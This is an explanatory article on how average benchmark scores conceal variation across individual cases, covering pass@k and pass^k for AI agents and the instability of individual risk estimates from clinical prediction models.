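# Variation Across Individual Cases Behind Average AI Benchmark Scores

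## What an average score says and leaves out

Researchers usually report how well an AI system works as an average over many cases. For a language model, the average is typically the share of test questions it answers correctly. For a model that estimates patients' risk of disease, it is a handful of statistics computed over hundreds or thousands of patients. Two systems with the same averages can still give quite different results for a particular question or patient. Statisticians and AI researchers disagree about how much that matters. Their disagreement is hard to follow without some vocabulary, because "variation across individual cases" can mean several things.

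### How a benchmark score comes about

A benchmark is a fixed set of cases with a rule for grading each one. A *case* can be a question, a task for an agent (a language model that acts through software tools) or, in medicine, a patient. A *run* is one attempt by a system at a case, under stated settings.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of customer-service tasks. In one retail task, a second language model plays a customer who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, the customer wants whichever saves more money, and wants to hear both amounts. The agent talks with this customer and calls functions that look up and change orders. When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the single correct final state and checks whether the agent's messages contained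 the two amounts. The run scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is the mean of these scores over all the tasks.

Benchmarks often run each case only once. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites SWE-bench as an example, a widely used test of whether agents can resolve reported issues in real software, which evaluates one attempt per issue. The resulting mean success rate is still the dominant way to score agents, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

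An average score can describe a model's performance on the benchmark's own questions, or it can estimate performance on all the similar questions the benchmark's builders might have written. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses it as an estimate and treats the benchmark's questions as a random draw from a large, unseen population.

### How a clinical risk model is scored

A clinical risk model outputs a probability instead of an answer, so grading works differently. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses ADNEX as its example, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant. The data cover 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumor.

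*Discrimination* is how well the model ranks patients with the event above patients without it. The usual measure is the AUROC, also called the c-statistic. Across all possible pairs of one woman with a malignant tumor and one with a benign tumor, it is the share in which the model gave the first woman the higher risk. Random guessing scores 0.5, a perfect ranking scores 1, and ADNEX scored 0.91.

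*Calibration* is agreement between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies in groups of patients. For example, among people with an estimated risk of 20%, about 20% should have the event. ADNEX did less well on calibration, with 23% more malignant tumors than its probabilities implied. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated, since dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged. Good calibration does not guarantee good ranking either. A model that gave all 894 women the same risk of 49% would match the observed frequency almost perfectly but could not rank them.

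A doctor also needs a *decision threshold*, the risk above which to intervene. A common threshold for ADNEX is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. At that threshold, the model classified 578 women as high risk, 164 of whom had benign tumors, and 316 as low risk, 20 of whom had malignant ones.

All of these are statements about groups. The strictest form of calibration would require predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies for every combination of patient characteristics, which Van Calster and colleagues consider practically unachievable.

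### What can vary

Some cases are harder than others. The *per-case success probability* $p_i$ is the share of runs on case $i$ that would succeed if the system attempted it many times under the same settings. *Between-case variation* is how much $p_i$ differs from case to case.

*Within-case variation* means getting different results on the same case. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Rewording the question or grading the answer again can also change the result. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats wording and repetition as separate sources of variance, and counts a reworded prompt as the same case only if it still measures the same thing. Under that condition, a rewording that makes a question easier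 creates a new case.

*Between-model variation* is the difference in results on the same case between models, or modelling choices, that perform about equally well on average. It is the main concern in medicine. A fitted regression formula always gives the same patient the same risk, but another research team with a different sample of patients would have fitted a different formula. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, call the set of models that could have resulted a multiverse. In one of their examples, a patient's estimated risk of heart disease is above the 10% at which a doctor might prescribe a statin, but many of the other possible models put it below 10%.

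The clinical work repeatedly uses two measures of this spread. The *95% range* is the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the risks that many plausible models estimate for one patient. *Decision uncertainty* is the share of those models whose estimates fall on the minority side of the decision threshold, from 0 when all the estimates are on the same side to 0.5 when they split evenly. Machine-learning researchers call it *predictive multiplicity* when models with nearly equal average performance produce different decisions for individual cases.

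These measures draw on an older distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, explain it with two patients whom the best possible model cannot tell apart. One may develop the disease and the other not because of *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is chance in the outcome itself and does not make the prediction wrong. *Epistemic* uncertainty is ignorance of what the best possible model is. It shows up as variation between models, and better data and methods can reduce it, at least in part.

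The distinction fits language models less neatly. The correct answer to an arithmetic question doesn't depend on chance, so when a model gets it right on four runs out of five, the randomness comes from the system. A patient's outcome, by contrast, happens once, and nobody can rerun it to see how often it would be the same.

### Two systems that score 80%

Suppose system A has an 80% chance of succeeding on each of 100 cases, while system B always succeeds on 80 of the cases and always fails on the other 20. Both have an expected score of 80%.

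Two measures based on repeated runs pull them apart. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs on a case succeeds, averaged over cases. *Pass^k*, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the chance that all $k$ runs succeed, again averaged over cases. With $k=1$ both reduce to ordinary accuracy, or pass@1. If the runs on a case are independent,

$$\text{pass@}k = \text{mean of } 1-(1-p_i)^k, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \text{mean of } p_i^k.$$

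The formulas apply only if each run starts fresh. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that earlier attempts must leave nothing changed for later ones, so if an agent has issued a refund, the database must be reset before its next try.

For A, the chance of eight successes in a row is $0.8^8$, or about 0.17, and the chance of eight failures in a row is $0.2^8$, less than three in a million. B gets the same result every time it repeats a given case.

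| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Pass@8 | almost 1 | 0.80 |
| Pass^8 | 0.17 | 0.80 |

Which system is better depends on the use. A programmer who can test each attempt automatically would prefer A, because a few retries will solve nearly everything. A company whose agent repeatedly handles the same kinds of request might well prefer B, especially if it can identify the 20 cases that fail and send them to a person. Rabanser and colleagues criticize accuracy in general for not distinguishing an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails equally often but at random.

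A and B are also the two extremes. For any mean score $m$, pass^k ranges from $m^k$, which is A's value, to $m$, which is B's. With the mean held fixed, a system with larger differences between cases can therefore be more dependable when each case is repeated.

### Splitting the variance

The *law of total variance* turns this contrast into an equation. Pick a case at random, run the system on it once, and record 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then

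$$m(1-m) = \text{Var}(p_i) + \text{mean of } p_i(1-p_i).$$

The left side is the total variance of a right-or-wrong score with mean $m$. The first term on the right is the between-case variance, and the second is the within-case variance. The equation holds because the variance of the $p_i$ is the mean of $p_i^2$ minus $m^2$, and the mean of $p_i(1-p_i)$ is $m$ minus the mean of $p_i^2$, so their sum is $m-m^2$.

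For A and B, the total variance is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. System A has the same $p_i$ on every case, so its between-case variance is zero and all 0.16 is within cases. System B gets the same result each time it repeats a case, so all 0.16 is between cases. Most systems should fall between these two extremes. In Miller's example, success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the total variance is 1/4, with 1/12 between cases and 1/6 within them.

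Real systems with nearly equal averages can differ widely in how consistently they succeed at the same task. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave each model 20 runs at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.31% of runs and Kimi-K3, a Chinese model with openly available weights, on 57.37%. But GPT-6 Astra succeeded all 20 times on 46.89% of the tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so on only 17.60%, though it succeeded at least once on 93.89%.

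The standard errors that Li and colleagues report let us estimate roughly how much of each model's variance lies between tasks. Squaring the standard error across tasks (2.03 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra, 1.55 for Kimi-K3) and multiplying by 507 gives the variance of the per-task success rates. This is about 0.21 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.12 for Kimi-K3, out of a total variance of about 0.24 for each. So roughly 85% of GPT-6 Astra's variance lies between tasks, compared with about half of Kimi-K3's. Before rounding, both shares are slightly too high because 20 runs give a noisy estimate of each success rate, but the gap between the models is far larger than that error.

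Like systems, tests with similar average scores can differ in how results vary across questions. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards institute, describes two sets of questions on which a group of language models averaged about 83%. One set asked about simple tables of data and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. Results on each question were more consistent in the table set than in the logic set, but success rates varied more from question to question.

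### Why one run per case is not enough

All of these comparisons rely on repeated runs. If each case is run only once, it is impossible to tell from the scores how much of the variance is of each kind, however many cases the benchmark has.

Suppose that the benchmark's builders draw $N$ cases independently from a large pool, and the system gets one run at each. A given draw might be an easy case or a hard one. Averaged over everything it might be, the chance of success is the mean of the $p_i$, which is $m$. The results are therefore $N$ independent successes or failures, each with success probability $m$, and the probability of any particular record with $s$ successes is

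$$m^s(1-m)^{N-s}.$$

Only $m$ appears in this expression. Every possible record is therefore equally likely whether the pool has A's pattern of success probabilities or B's, so no calculation on the record can give evidence for one pattern over the other.

Treating the 100 cases as fixed does not help distinguish A from B when all we have is a single score of 80. Over repeated passes through the benchmark, B would score exactly 80 each time, while A's score would vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. But one pass with 80 successes and 20 failures fits both systems, because it doesn't show whether a failed case would fail every time or failed by chance.

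Error bars do not distinguish A from B either. The usual standard error for a right-or-wrong score is $\sqrt{m(1-m)/N}$, which is 4 percentage points for both. Wang (2025) observes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that such standard errors add no information, because they are a simple function of the accuracy printed next to them.

If the cases carry labels, breaking the score down by label can show some of the variation between cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 80.71% of runs in Li and colleagues' retail tasks but on 49.95% in their travel-booking tasks, and a gap that large would probably show up with one run per task. Within each group of tasks, though, the average has the same limitation.

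The chance that two runs on a random case both succeed, called pass^2, is the mean of $p_i^2$, which equals $m^2 + \text{Var}(p_i)$. This is 0.64 for A and 0.80 for B. Pass^2 and the mean together therefore determine the whole split, although estimating them well from a limited number of runs takes care.

### The three views

One view is that the average conceals what matters, because each patient or user has only one case. Another is that researchers should report the average, because a hospital or company adopts a system for everyone it serves and the benefit across all those cases is real. A third is that an individual has no single true risk, because a probability belongs to a *reference class*, the group of cases treated as alike, and each person belongs to countless such groups. These views can overlap, and Barreñada and colleagues accept something from each. The views differ on how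 large the variation is, whether it shrinks as models improve, whom it affects, how to measure it, and what a test can establish about the next case.

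## The clinical argument that good models give unstable individual risks

The best evidence for the view that an average hides what matters comes from medicine, where a single risk estimate can determine whether a patient has an operation or takes a drug for decades. Because of how the usual performance measures are calculated, models that score equally well can give the same patient very different risks.

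### Two patients who trade risks

Suppose two patients will never develop a disease. One model gives the first patient a risk of 0.05 and the second a risk of 0.30. Doctors treat anyone at 0.10 or above, so they treat only the second patient. Another model swaps these two patients' risks and leaves everyone else's the same, so doctors who use it treat only the first patient.

No standard measure distinguishes the two models. The AUROC is the same because both models place one patient without the event at 0.05 and another at 0.30. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the risk and the outcome, coded 1 or 0, and these two patients add $0.05^2 + 0.30^2 = 0.0925$ to the sum in either order. Calibration is the same because every group of patients with similar estimated risks keeps the same number of patients and events. The number of unnecessary treatments doesn't change either.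 All of these measures depend only on the collection of (risk, outcome) pairs, not on which patient each pair belongs to. In the ADNEX data, shuffling the estimated risks among the 460 women with benign tumors would leave the AUROC at 0.91.

The averages do constrain the risks a model can give to large groups. Suppose the two patients represent two large groups of patients, who develop the disease 5% and 30% of the time. Swapping the two groups' risks would ruin the calibration, because 30% of the people with a stated risk of 5% would fall ill. But the averages constrain very little about the risks a model gives to people with rare combinations of characteristics, and once a model uses a dozen predictors, almost everyone has a rare combination. How much real models differ in the risks they give to the same person is an empirical question.

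### Drawing the patients again

The simplest reason for models to differ is chance variation in which patients end up in the data. Riley and Collins (2023) simulated this in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*. They invented a population in which half the people have the event and a single predictor determines each person's true risk. They drew 100 people at random and fitted a model to the real predictor and ten irrelevant ones, using lasso regression, which shrinks the effects of weak predictors toward zero. Then they applied the model to 100,000 other people. They did this 1,000 times, drawing a new 100 people each time.

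Riley and Collins distinguish four levels at which a model's risks can be stable:

- **The mean risk over everybody.** In the simulation, 95% of the models put it between 0.42 and 0.58, when the truth was 0.5.
- **The whole distribution of risks.** Its shape differed noticeably from one model to another, and so did the calibration curves.
- **The mean risk in a subgroup.** For people with low values of the real predictor, it ran mainly from 0.1 to 0.3.
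- **The risk of one individual.** A randomly chosen person with a true risk of about 0.5 got estimates from 0.14 to 0.85.

More data helps at every level, but estimating individual risks takes by far the most. A sample of 385 is enough to estimate an overall risk of 0.5 to within 0.05, since $1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 / 0.05^2$ is about 384. At that size, the calibration curves began to stabilize, but individual risk estimates still varied a great deal. Even with a sample of 5,000, the estimate for someone with a true risk of 0.5 could be off by about 0.1.

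In a simulation the true risks are known. With real patients they are not, and researchers can't usually go back and collect 1,000 new datasets either. Riley and Collins recommend a *bootstrap*, which uses the one available dataset as a stand-in for the population:

1. Build the model from the original $N$ patients and record the risk it gives each of them.
2. Draw $N$ patients from that dataset with replacement. Some will appear more than once, and about 37% will not appear at all.
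3. Repeat the entire model-building procedure on the new sample, including any selection of predictors and tuning of settings.
4. Use the new model to estimate the risk of every patient in the original dataset.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 bootstrap models.

Each patient now has an original risk $\hat p_i$ and $B$ alternatives $\hat p_{bi}$, one from each bootstrap model. The alternatives give that patient's 95% range. The *mean absolute prediction error*, or MAPE, is the average distance from the original:

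$$\text{MAPE}_i = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} |\hat p_{bi} - \hat p_i|.$$

If a patient's original risk is 0.20 and three bootstrap models give 0.10, 0.25 and 0.45, the distances from the original are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.25, and the MAPE is 0.13. The word "error" is a little misleading, since nobody knows the patient's true risk and the formula measures only how far the bootstrap models disagree with the original.

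Riley and colleagues ran this procedure on GUSTO-I, a trial dataset of 40,830 people who had had a heart attack, 2,851 of whom died within 30 days. With all the data, a lasso regression on eight predictors had a c-statistic of 0.80, and its risk estimates were very stable. Someone with an estimated risk of 0.20 in the original model got estimates between 0.15 and 0.25 from the bootstrap models. They then repeated the procedure with only 500 of the patients, 35 of whom died. The c-statistic was 0.82, slightly better than before, and for 95% of the bootstrap models it was between 0.77 and 0.82. But someone with an estimated risk of 0.20 now got estimates from about 0 to 0.8. Some people at that risk had a 15–20% chance that another model would put them below a treatment threshold of 0.10.

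Individual risks were also unstable when Riley and Collins used a sample that met their group's minimum size. With 752 of the same patients and seven predictors, the c-statistic was about 0.79, but people with an original risk of 0.4 had a bootstrap range of roughly 0.2 to 0.6. The sample with 35 deaths was too small for eight predictors by the group's guidelines, so that example alone could be read as only a warning against bad practice.

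Instability also depended on the modelling method. On those 752 patients, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) with its software's default settings had an average MAPE of 0.047. Limiting each tree to a depth of three reduced this to 0.019, the same as for the lasso regression. Holding back 300 of the patients to recalibrate the forest raised it again to 0.045, mostly because this left fewer patients to build the forest. Modellers can therefore reduce some of the instability by making different decisions, without collecting more data.

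### How many patients it takes

Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of sample size on the stability of risk scores*, had enough data to draw repeated real samples instead of bootstrapping. They took 1.87 million women and 1.79 million men from a database of English primary-care records and treated them as the whole population. For each of several sample sizes, they drew 1,000 samples, fitted a model of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease to each, and applied every model to a separate, more recent group of patients. They also fitted a reference model to the whole population. The table gives their results for women whose risk was 9–10% according to the reference model, just under England's 10% threshold for a statin.

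| Women in the sample | C-statistic, middle 95% of models | Width of the middle 90% of a woman's risks (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,434 | 0.802–0.864 | 14.41 points |
| 2,954 | 0.856–0.867 | 9.61 points |
| 10,000 | 0.865–0.868 | 5.23 points |
| 50,000 | 0.867–0.868 | 2.29 points |
| 100,000 | 0.868–0.868 | 1.60 points |

The smallest size is the minimum under a published formula, and the next gives ten events per predictor, an old rule of thumb. By 10,000 women the c-statistic has almost stopped changing, yet the range for one woman is still more than half as wide as the risk itself. Several well-known calculators were built from samples of about this size. The US pooled cohort equations, for example, used data from 9,098 white women and 11,240 white men, and the version for African-American men used data from only 1,647.

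Keeping only the best models made individual risks only modestly more stable when Pate and colleagues tried it with samples of 10,000. When they kept the third of models with the highest c-statistics, the range for women at 9–10% shrank from 5.23 to 4.27 points. Keeping the third with the best overall calibration shrank it only to 4.78. A researcher with one dataset also would not know which third their model was in.

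The effect on treatment depends heavily on sample size. With the smallest samples, 26.91% of patients with a reference risk of 14–15% would fall below the statin threshold, compared with 2.50% with samples of 10,000 and 0.01% with samples of 50,000. QRISK3, a calculator for the English health service, was developed from the records of nearly 8 million people and should be almost free of this sampling variation. Bigger databases would solve the problem if sampling variation were its only cause.

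### Different choices with the same patients

Researchers with the same records still have to choose predictors, a modelling technique and a way to fill in missing measurements. In 2005 Steyerberg, Eijkemans and colleagues reported that equally valid regression models gave divergent predictions of death after a heart attack. The later cardiovascular studies found the same divergence in samples so large that sampling variation hardly matters.

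In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) started from QRISK2, the version English doctors were then using, and made plausible additions one at a time. They used records of about 3.9 million patients. Model A had QRISK2's predictors and model B had QRISK3's. Model C added others from the medical literature, such as anxiety and alcohol abuse. Model D added the calendar year, and model E added the patient's region. Model F used the same formula as E but filled in missing measurements with plausible individual values instead of averages.

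Among women whose risk model A estimated at 9–10%, the middle 95% of model F's estimates ranged from 4.4% to 16.3%. Model A's ordinary confidence interval, which reflects only sampling, averaged 9.1% to 9.9%. Harrell's C, a version of the c-statistic for events that happen over time, rose only from 0.86 to 0.87, so the performance figures gave almost no sign that individual risks had changed.

The meaning of the 4.4% to 16.3% spread is less clear. Calendar year was the largest single contributor. Cardiovascular disease became about 4% less common each year in these records, and a model that leaves this out overestimates the risk of recent patients. Pate and colleagues estimate that switching from model A to model F would move 3.8 million people in England from above the statin threshold to below it. That looks more like an omission in one model than a disagreement between two equally good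 models. A calibration check on recent patients would reveal the problem, but checking a ten-year risk requires ten years of follow-up.

The year does not explain the whole range, which was already 7.7% to 16.1% under model C, before the year was added. The range also covers different women, whereas the sampling study followed one woman across many models. A model with more predictors is supposed to separate women whom a simpler model groups together, so some of the spread may reflect better information. No performance measure can settle which group a woman should be counted in.

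A patient's estimated risk also depends on the practice where they are registered. In another analysis of English records, covering 3.6 million patients at 392 practices, researchers kept QRISK3's formula but let the overall level of risk vary by practice. The middle 95% of patients with a QRISK3 risk of 10% then had risks from 7.2% to 13.7%. The practice effects had a standard deviation of about 0.17 on a logarithmic scale, so a practice two standard deviations above the mean has about $e^{0.34} = 1.4$ times the usual rate of disease. For someone at 10%, that gives a risk of $1 - 0.9^{1.4}$, or about 13.7%. In simulated data with no real differences between practices, the standard deviation was only about 0.01, so chance can't be the main explanation. The c-statistic barely changed, from 0.850 to 0.852. However, practices differ in how they record illness, which could explain some of the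 apparent difference in risk.

In *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models*, Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2020) applied 19 kinds of model, including neural networks, random forests and several regressions, to the records of 3.6 million patients. The models all had c-statistics of about 0.87 and Brier scores of about 0.03. But for patients whose risk QRISK3 put at 9.5–10.5%, one of the random forests predicted risks of 2.9–9.2% and one of the neural networks predicted 2.4–7.2%.

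Both of those ranges lie entirely below 9.5%, which should make a reader suspicious. Many of the machine-learning models counted patients who had left their practice or died during the study as if they had stayed free of cardiovascular disease for the full ten years. These models therefore underestimated risk substantially, as the calibration plots showed. The Brier score hardly reacts to an error of this kind. If a fraction $q$ of a group has the event and a model gives them all the risk $p$, their expected score is

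$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

For a group at 10%, halving the estimate to 5% raises the expected score only from 0.0900 to 0.0925.

Of the patients whose risk was above 7.5% under QRISK3, 57.8% would fall below that threshold under another model. This figure needs some discounting because errors in some of the models explain part of it, but not all. When Li and colleagues removed the patients with incomplete follow-up, the level of the risks changed but the disagreement about individuals remained.

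### 59,400 models and 100 patients

While each of those studies varied one or two things, Barreñada and colleagues varied many at once in models for diagnosing ovarian tumors. They also sorted the epistemic uncertainty into three kinds.

*Estimation uncertainty* comes from having a limited number of patients, and the bootstrap measures it. *Model uncertainty* comes from not knowing the best way to build the model, such as which algorithm and predictors to use. *Applicability uncertainty* comes from differences between the setting that supplied the data and other settings. Hospitals may use different test kits for the same blood marker, define the outcome differently, or have different values missing. One hospital's patients may also be sicker than another's, and a hospital's patients may change over the years as referral habits change.

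The study used a fairly ordinary setup, described in *Towards Trustworthy Patient-level Predictions* (Steyerberg, 2026), a keynote by one of its authors. The data came from 1,133 patients in Leuven, Belgium, 37% of whom had a malignant tumor. The researchers set aside 100 patients at random as a fixed test set and drew samples of 400 from the rest. The main model was a logistic regression on six predictors, including age, tumor size and CA125, a blood marker that was missing for 31% of patients. The usual formula requires at least 359 patients for such a model, so the samples were large enough by that standard.

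The researchers then defined 594 modelling scenarios and ran each on 100 different training samples, which gave 59,400 models for each of three training sizes. The larger samples came from synthetic data. Every model estimated the risk of cancer for the same 100 patients. For comparison, the rows marked "sample only" use a single scenario with 100 samples.

| Training patients | What varied | Mean AUROC (lowest–highest) | Mean 95% range | Mean decision uncertainty |
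|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Sample only | 0.92 (0.89–0.93) | 0.22 | 6% |
| 2,000 | Sample only | 0.92 (0.91–0.93) | 0.10 | 2% |
| 10,000 | Sample only | 0.93 (0.92–0.93) | 0.04 | 1% |
| 400 | Everything | 0.92 (0.79–0.98) | 0.46 | 12% |
| 2,000 | Everything | 0.93 (0.84–0.98) | 0.41 | 11% |
| 10,000 | Everything | 0.93 (0.83–0.98) | 0.39 | 11% |

More data nearly eliminates the disagreement when only the sample varies, but when everything varies, 25 times as much data reduces the mean 95% range only from 0.46 to 0.39. With 10,000 training patients, the range was as small as 0.06 for one test patient and as large as 0.98 for another, so the models as a whole give no information about the second patient's risk.

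The figures for decision uncertainty are less dramatic. At a threshold of 10%, a randomly chosen model differs from the majority only 11% or 12% of the time. If the decision uncertainty for one patient is $d$, two random models disagree about her with probability $2d(1-d)$. Averaged over patients, the probability of disagreement is at most $2 \times 0.12 \times 0.88$, or about 21%.

The two measures differ because a wide range often lies entirely on one side of the threshold. If the models estimate a woman's risk at anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, they all lead to the same decision. Riley and colleagues make the same point about intervals from 0.3 to 1 when the threshold is 0.05 to 0.10. Decision uncertainty is the better guide for a patient who only wants to know whether to have surgery. If she wants to know how likely she is to have cancer, or to weigh that likelihood against her feelings about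 an operation, the full 95% range matters.

### Which models belong in the count

Barreñada and colleagues acknowledge that they used synthetic data for part of the study and had no protocol fixed in advance. They also acknowledge that cancer was common among these patients. Risks in the middle of the scale can vary more than risks near zero, so the same analysis for a rare disease would probably give smaller ranges.

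The missing protocol is probably the most important of these, because the ranges in the lower half of the table depend on the list of scenarios. A bootstrap range estimates the spread over the samples that chance could have produced, but there is no comparable population of modelling scenarios to sample from. All 594 scenarios count equally, so adding variants of a poor method would widen the range, and adding near-copies of a good one would narrow it.

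The results suggest that a competent modeller would reject some of the 594 models. Even with 10,000 training patients, one model had an AUROC of 0.83, and a calibration index that runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 was as high as 0.55. Some models had negative clinical utility, which means that doctors would do better without them. With only 100 test patients, the extremes are partly noise, but the mean AUROC of 0.93 still averages over some models that nobody should use. The finding that "good models disagree" is weaker to the extent that the disagreement comes from bad models.

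One remedy would be to drop the poor performers and compute the ranges again. In Pate and colleagues' sampling study, keeping the best third of models narrowed the ranges by 8% to 23%, depending on the measure of quality. A 23% cut would take the ovarian range from 0.39 to 0.30, which is still very wide. This is only a rough guess, because the study's 1,000 models all followed the same recipe, and screening might narrow the ranges much more when the recipes differ.

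An experiment recounted in Steyerberg's keynote also suggests that competent people make very different choices. Twenty-nine teams of analysts received the same data on soccer players and the same question, whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Their estimated odds ratios ran from 0.89, a slight effect in the opposite direction, to 2.93, nearly triple the odds. Estimating an association is a different task from predicting a patient's risk, but analysts have similar freedom to choose in both.

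Statisticians who worry about instability disagree on how much of this variation to count. Riley and colleagues keep the method fixed in their multiverse. They accept that including other researchers' preferences would make it more diverse, but consider this usually unnecessary or uninformative. They treat differences between countries or settings as a separate question of whether a model transfers. Under this narrower definition, the relevant numbers are in the upper half of the ovarian table, and a large enough dataset fixes the problem. Barreñada and colleagues count all the variation, and under their definition the problem remains even with a large dataset.

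The best definition may depend on who is asking. A hospital that wants to know whether its model would have differed if developed on other patients needs only the narrow one. A patient has no reason to care whether her risk estimate is off because of sampling luck or because the model came from a hospital with a different test kit. But her own hospital can resolve some of the applicability uncertainty, since it knows which kit it uses and can check the model on its own patients. Treating the kit as unknown would overstate the uncertainty that has to remain in her estimate.

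### What developers could report

Most clinical models output a single number with no indication of how uncertain it is. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, argue that models should report this uncertainty because it would help others appraise a model and could affect what a doctor and patient decide together. The multiverse paper more specifically recommends that model developers report the MAPE and plots of how much the individual risks, classifications and calibration curves vary across bootstrap models. Riley and colleagues would also have a hospital choose the more stable of two models with similar c-statistics and clinical utility.

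A range such as "5% to 16%" can be hard for a patient to interpret. *Effective sample size* expresses the same information as a number of people. Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025) define it by comparing the model with a much simpler way to estimate a risk, which is to find $N^*$ people with exactly the patient's characteristics and count how many have the event. The estimate from such a count has variance $p(1-p)/N^*$. Setting this equal to the variance of the model's estimate gives

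$$N^* = \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{\text{Var}(\hat p)}.$$

If a patient's estimated risk is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.04, then $N^*$ is $0.16/0.0016 = 100$. The estimate is as precise as the event rate observed in 100 people just like her.

The figures from Pate and colleagues' sampling study can be converted approximately into effective sample sizes by assuming that the estimates follow a bell curve, so that the middle 90% spans 3.29 standard deviations. For a woman at 9–10% risk, the effective sample size is about 340 for a model built from 10,000 women and about 45 for one built from 1,434. The first figure is far below 10,000 because most of those women are unlike her, and the model has to estimate from them how much each characteristic matters.

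Effective sample size differs from patient to patient and is lower for someone with an unusual combination of characteristics. Thomassen and colleagues point out that a model's predictions may therefore be certain enough for some patients but not for others. Standard performance measures do not show this difference, which they raise as a concern about fairness. Flexible methods tend to give lower effective sample sizes. Steyerberg reports low values for neural networks, random forests and XGBoost, another method that combines many decision trees. He suggests studying whether developers should give up some performance on the population for more certainty about individuals.

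Nobody has settled how large the number should be. Steyerberg suggests a minimum of 10 as a question for research. For a patient with a predicted risk of 0.20, that would allow a standard error of about 0.13. The resulting interval would run from near zero to about 0.45, which is probably too wide to help her make a decision.

The measure also covers only estimation uncertainty. For a woman at 9–10% in the QRISK2-style model, the confidence interval of 9.1% to 9.9% corresponds to an effective sample size of roughly 20,000. By that measure her risk estimate is very precise, but one in twenty women in her position would get an estimate below 4.4% or above 16.3% if their doctors used model F.

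## The case for judging systems by their average

A doctor who learns that a patient's risk could be anywhere from 5% to 16% still has to decide whether to treat her. Defenders of averages start from that decision. They can accept that the ranges in the clinical studies are real and still argue that they usually shouldn't change what the doctor does, which model a hospital adopts or how researchers rank AI systems.

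In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl argued in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* that statistical methods predict behavior better than clinicians do. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that this follows almost by definition if decisions are "evaluated only on average". Suppose a clinic records the same ten facts about every patient. For each combination of facts, one choice has the lowest average loss, and a statistical rule with enough data will pick it. A clinician who uses only those facts and departs from the rule can only do worse on average. To beat it, she has to notice something that the clinic doesn't record. Recht also thinks such rules have drawbacks that this kind of evaluation leaves out, including the erosion of clinicians' expertise and the loss of their discretion.

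### Why the mean risk is enough for a decision

Statisticians often measure the value of a treatment policy by its *net benefit*. Each necessary treatment counts as 1, and each unnecessary one subtracts a penalty that depends on the decision threshold $t$. A doctor who treats at a risk of 10% accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so the penalty is 1/9, or $t/(1-t)$ in general. Not treating counts as 0. For a patient with risk $p$, the expected net benefit of treatment is

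$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

This is a straight line in $p$, so if the doctor is unsure of $p$, the expected net benefit depends only on the mean of the plausible risks, not their spread.

Suppose a patient's risk is 0.05 with probability 0.6 and 0.425 with probability 0.4, and the treatment threshold is 0.10. Out of 1,000 such patients, 30 of the 600 at lower risk and 170 of the 400 at higher risk would fall ill, for a total of 200 and a mean risk of 0.20. Treating everyone gives a net benefit of $200 - 800/9$, or about 111, which is 0.111 per patient. Treating nobody gives 0, so the doctor should treat, even though the patient's risk is more likely than not to be below the threshold and a majority vote among plausible models would be against treatment.

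Suppose a test could show which of the two risks is correct. The doctor would treat only the 400 high-risk patients, and the net benefit would rise to $170 - 230/9$, or about 144. The gain of 0.033 per patient is the *expected value of perfect information*. *Uncertainty and Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson, 2021) brought this quantity from decision analysis to risk models, to measure the net benefit lost because developers have only a limited sample of patients. In the example, the test is worth doing if the burden of testing 30 patients is smaller than the benefit of one necessary treatment. Without such a test, the doctor should still treat.

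Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, apply the same reasoning to choosing a model. They imagine a statistician who has to catch a train and can take either of two buses. Past data suggest that one bus gets there on time 70% of the time and the other 67%, a difference far from statistically significant. He should still take the first bus, since he has to take one and nothing else favors the second. Afterwards he might collect more data for the next trip. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (2024) makes the same distinction between an "adoption decision", which uncertainty should not affect, and a "research decision", which it should.

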